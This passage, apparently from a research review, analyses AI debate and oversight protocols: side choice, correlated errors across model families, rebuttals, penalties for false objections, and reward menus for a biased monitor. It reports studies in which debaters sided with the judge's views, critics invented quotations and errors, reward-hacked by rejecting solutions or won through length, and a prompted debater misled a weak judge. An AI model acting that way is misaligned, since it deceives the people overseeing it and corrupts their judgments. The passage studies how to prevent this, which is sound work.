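Letting debaters choose their side also encourages them to defend what the judge already believes. Suppose defending the truth adds five percentage points to a debater's chance of winning, and defending the judge's opinion adds ten. The debater will then always defend the judge's opinion, and the judge can learn nothing about the truth from its choice. Carro and colleagues' models often switched to the judge's side after reading a description of the judge. If both debaters choose freely, they may choose the same side, and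 the judge won't hear the case for the other. A developer can hide the judge's opinions or vary the judges, but a model may still learn in training what most judges believe.

Another safeguard is to let one debater choose which answer to defend and have the other oppose it. In Kenton and colleagues' version, judges caught more wrong answers than in a consultancy but did somewhat worse when the chosen answer was right. The model's preferred answer was right for 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the task, so the losses on right answers can outweigh the gains on wrong ones. On the reading tasks, consultancy with a free choice of answer led to higher overall accuracy than this form of debate.

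In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic could agree with the proposed answer, and both debaters could win. In three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in a consultancy and rejected right answers about as often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and debate had no effect. Those judges also checked the answer themselves much less often once they had a critic's opinion to summarise.

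Allowing a critic to agree has little effect if its reward favours disagreement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions but earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. A critic prompted to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way.

### Debaters from different model families

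To avoid the biases that copies of one model share, a developer might pair models from different companies. This helps only if their biases are less correlated, and the improvement may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs from a set of 15 models. Both models in a pair judged the same claims, and the researchers counted how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of shared errors is

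p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. Replacing one with a more independent model, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2 per cent. But if the replacement accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the rate is 9.5 per cent, which removes most of the benefit.

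The correlations in this example come from the study, where one method of reading judgements from the models' internal activations gave 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If debaters' biases were correlated to the same degrees, choosing debaters from different families would reduce the squared error of their average report by about 7 per cent. The measured rate of shared errors fell from 9.8 per cent within families to 8.9 per cent across them. With another method, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

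Other studies also find that different models make similar mistakes. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Mixing model families may therefore help less as debaters improve.

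Mixed teams helped in some experiments but not in others. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three different small models that debated for three rounds did no better than a vote among nine separate answers from the same models. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed teams only occasionally beat the best team of identical models. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), when one member of a team was malicious, replacing an honest member with an honest model from another family improved the results. The models in all three studies worked towards a joint answer instead of arguing before a judge, so the results provide little evidence about role-induced bias.

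Mixing model families can't remove a shared bias that comes from the debate situation, such as a tendency to please the judge. Different models are also likely to differ in skill, which makes side-swapping more important. Testing debaters' biases on questions with known answers is therefore a better way to choose them than going by which company made them.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A developer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. A role could easily cause that kind of error, because a debater that has come to believe a change is safe will also deny that it is unsafe.

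### Rebuttals

Krishna and Morgan's rebuttal lets speakers with opposed biases correct each other along the whole scale. The closest real protocol is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution and Alice may reply. The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This weaker judge stayed more reliable when training included a reply, and Alice's accuracy came close to her accuracy with the ordinary judge and no reply.

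However, the transcripts don't look much like the theory. Bob invented quotations, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations, although the judge focused more on the mathematics. The assumption most likely to fail is that a debater accepts an honest statement when it has nothing to gain by objecting. A critic that is rewarded for every rejection always has a reason to object, so its objections are weak evidence that the solution is wrong.

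Without training, rebuttals seem to matter even less. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable change when they removed rebuttals, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

### Splitting the question

Battaglini's construction asks each speaker about something the speaker has no reason to distort. It fails if Alice defends every point of a code change and Bob attacks every point. But the developer can assign different roles. Alice could argue only that the risk of failure is low, and Bob only that the repair cost is high. The judge would then rely on Alice's estimate of the repair cost and Bob's estimate of the risk.

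The weak assumption here is that a debater's bias affects only its assigned topic. A model that argues for a low risk may also underestimate the cost. If this spillover is 0.03 and the judge accepts Alice's cost figure without adjustment, the judge's estimate will be 0.03 too low. The size of that error depends on the spillover, not on Alice's bias on her assigned topic, which could be much larger. No experiment has measured such spillovers in AI debaters.

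Dividing an answer into steps doesn't have the same effect alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also trained a model without an opponent to write its solutions in numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than a model's without this format, then fell quickly. The paper suggests that the format diverted effort from the mathematics.

### Setting a burden of proof

Under Vaccari's public advocacy, the second speaker can overturn the first one's report only with a claim that would hurt the second speaker more than it helped if the first had told the truth. In Elasky and colleagues' programming tasks, a similar rule could require the critic to name an input on which the program fails. If the judge can run the program on that input, a false objection can't succeed.

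When the judge can't check every objection, the developer has to penalise false ones. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the critic and the developer checks one objection in 20. A penalty of 20 for a false objection then gives an expected loss of 1, so the critic can't expect to gain by lying. This assumes that the critic knows when it is lying, which is the assumption most likely to fail. A critic that is 95 per cent sure of a false objection expects to lose only 0.05. The penalty also discourages honest critics that are unsure. One that is 80 per cent confident expects to lose 0.2 and will stay silent if the objection has less than a 20 per cent chance of winning.

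Some limit on critics does seem necessary. Without word limits, the critic in the debate-training research learned to write at length and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

### Rewards that depend on both debaters' answers

A developer can also change the debaters' rewards so that their biases no longer affect their answers. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies this with the squared-error payoffs of the cheap-talk models, and lets the developer add any reward to them. Each agent knows θ and chooses an answer a directly, so there is no judge to persuade.

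With two agents, the developer can make each one's reward depend on the gap between their answers. In the simplest case, the developer knows that the biases are equal and opposite but not how large they are. Suppose each agent's reward is reduced by a penalty of 4.5D², where D is the gap. If θ is 0.30 and the biases are −0.10 and +0.10, Alice and Bob would answer 0.20 and 0.40 without the penalty, but they answer 0.29 and 0.31 with it. The remaining gap of 0.02 is a tenth of the difference between their biases, so the developer can work out both biases from it. A larger penalty moves both answers closer to the truth.

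The agents can't settle on a wrong answer together, because their biases are equal and opposite. If both answers were 0.05 higher, Alice would be further from the answer she wants and Bob closer to his, so Alice would gain more by moving down than Bob would by moving up.

The method also works for unequal biases if the developer knows how they are related. If Bob's bias is always three times Alice's in the opposite direction, fines of 2D² for Alice and 7D² for Bob work. With biases of −0.05 and +0.15, Alice and Bob again answer 0.29 and 0.31. More generally, Bergemann and colleagues require the possible pairs of biases to lie on a known curve, so that each bias Alice could have goes with exactly one opposing bias for Bob. The curve is needed because the gap is a single number and could not otherwise identify both biases.

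If the developer has the wrong curve, the gap between the agents' answers won't reveal it. Suppose the biases are −0.05 and +0.15, but the developer assumes they are equal and opposite and fines both agents 4.5D². The agents then answer 0.34 and 0.36. The gap is still 0.02, but both answers are too high by about 0.05, the shared part of their biases. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how best to set the rewards when the two biases can vary independently.

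In a debate, Alice and Bob care more about the judge's estimate than about their own reports. When their biases are equal and opposite, the same fine still works if the judge uses the midpoint of the two reports. If θ is 0.30 and the biases are 0.10, they report about 0.294 and 0.306, and the judge answers 0.30. But the method needs a graded question and debaters who are free to give similar answers.

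### A biased monitor that chooses the rewards

A developer who doesn't know how the debaters' biases are related may have a weaker model that can detect those biases, for example by reading a debater's reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues consider a monitor that observes the stronger agent's bias b but not θ. The monitor has its own bias w, so its preferred answer is θ + w.

The human can choose how much power to give the monitor. At a minimum, the monitor can approve the agent or replace its answer with 1/2. It may also be able to restrict which answers the agent can give, or to set any reward. The table shows the human's expected squared error when w is 0.1 and all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

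| Monitor's power | Agent's bias is 0.3 | Agent has no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or replace the answer | 0.090 | 0 |
| Restrict the possible answers | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set any reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that can set any reward makes the agent give the monitor's preferred answer, θ + 0.1. For the human, this is much better than leaving a strongly biased agent alone, but worse than leaving an unbiased one alone.

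Bergemann and colleagues show how to get the right answer in both cases by limiting the monitor to a menu of rewards, with one option for each bias the agent might have. If the agent's bias is 0.3, the matching option subtracts 0.6a from its payoff, which exactly cancels the bias, so the agent answers θ. But a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would rather choose the option for 0.2, because the agent would then answer θ + 0.1.

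To prevent this, each option also allows two extreme answers outside the normal scale, such as 1.6 and −0.6. The rewards for these answers lead the agent to use them only if the monitor has misstated its bias. If the monitor chooses the option for 0.2, the agent answers 1.6 whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor's expected loss is then 0.030, compared with 0.010 if it chooses the correct option. The monitor therefore does best by choosing correctly, and the human learns θ. The human only needs to know an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

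This construction is sensitive to honest mistakes. If the monitor sincerely reads a bias of 0.30 as 0.28, the agent gives the extreme answer 2 per cent of the time, and the human's loss is about 0.008, compared with 0.0004 without the extreme answers. The extreme answers must also be possible. A failure probability cannot be 1.6, so a developer would need some other outcome that the monitor strongly dislikes, and would have to let it happen if the monitor chose wrongly.

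### Whether real models would respond this way

Neither construction requires the developer to know the right answer, which makes both attractive for overseeing stronger models. But both assume that the developer can set any rewards at no cost, and that agents add these rewards to fixed preferences and choose the answer with the highest total. Training may instead change the preferences, or teach a model to exploit errors in how the developer measures its behaviour.

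The closest evidence is mixed. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues, who recovered most of the accuracy lost to deceptive fine-tuning by training on scores that compare models' answers with each other. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewards overrode a prompt that told Alice to give wrong answers. But when the researchers prompted Bob to mislead a weak judge, Bob invented errors throughout training because the judge kept rewarding them.

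Even an agent that responds exactly as the model assumes will still report any mistaken belief that its role has given it.
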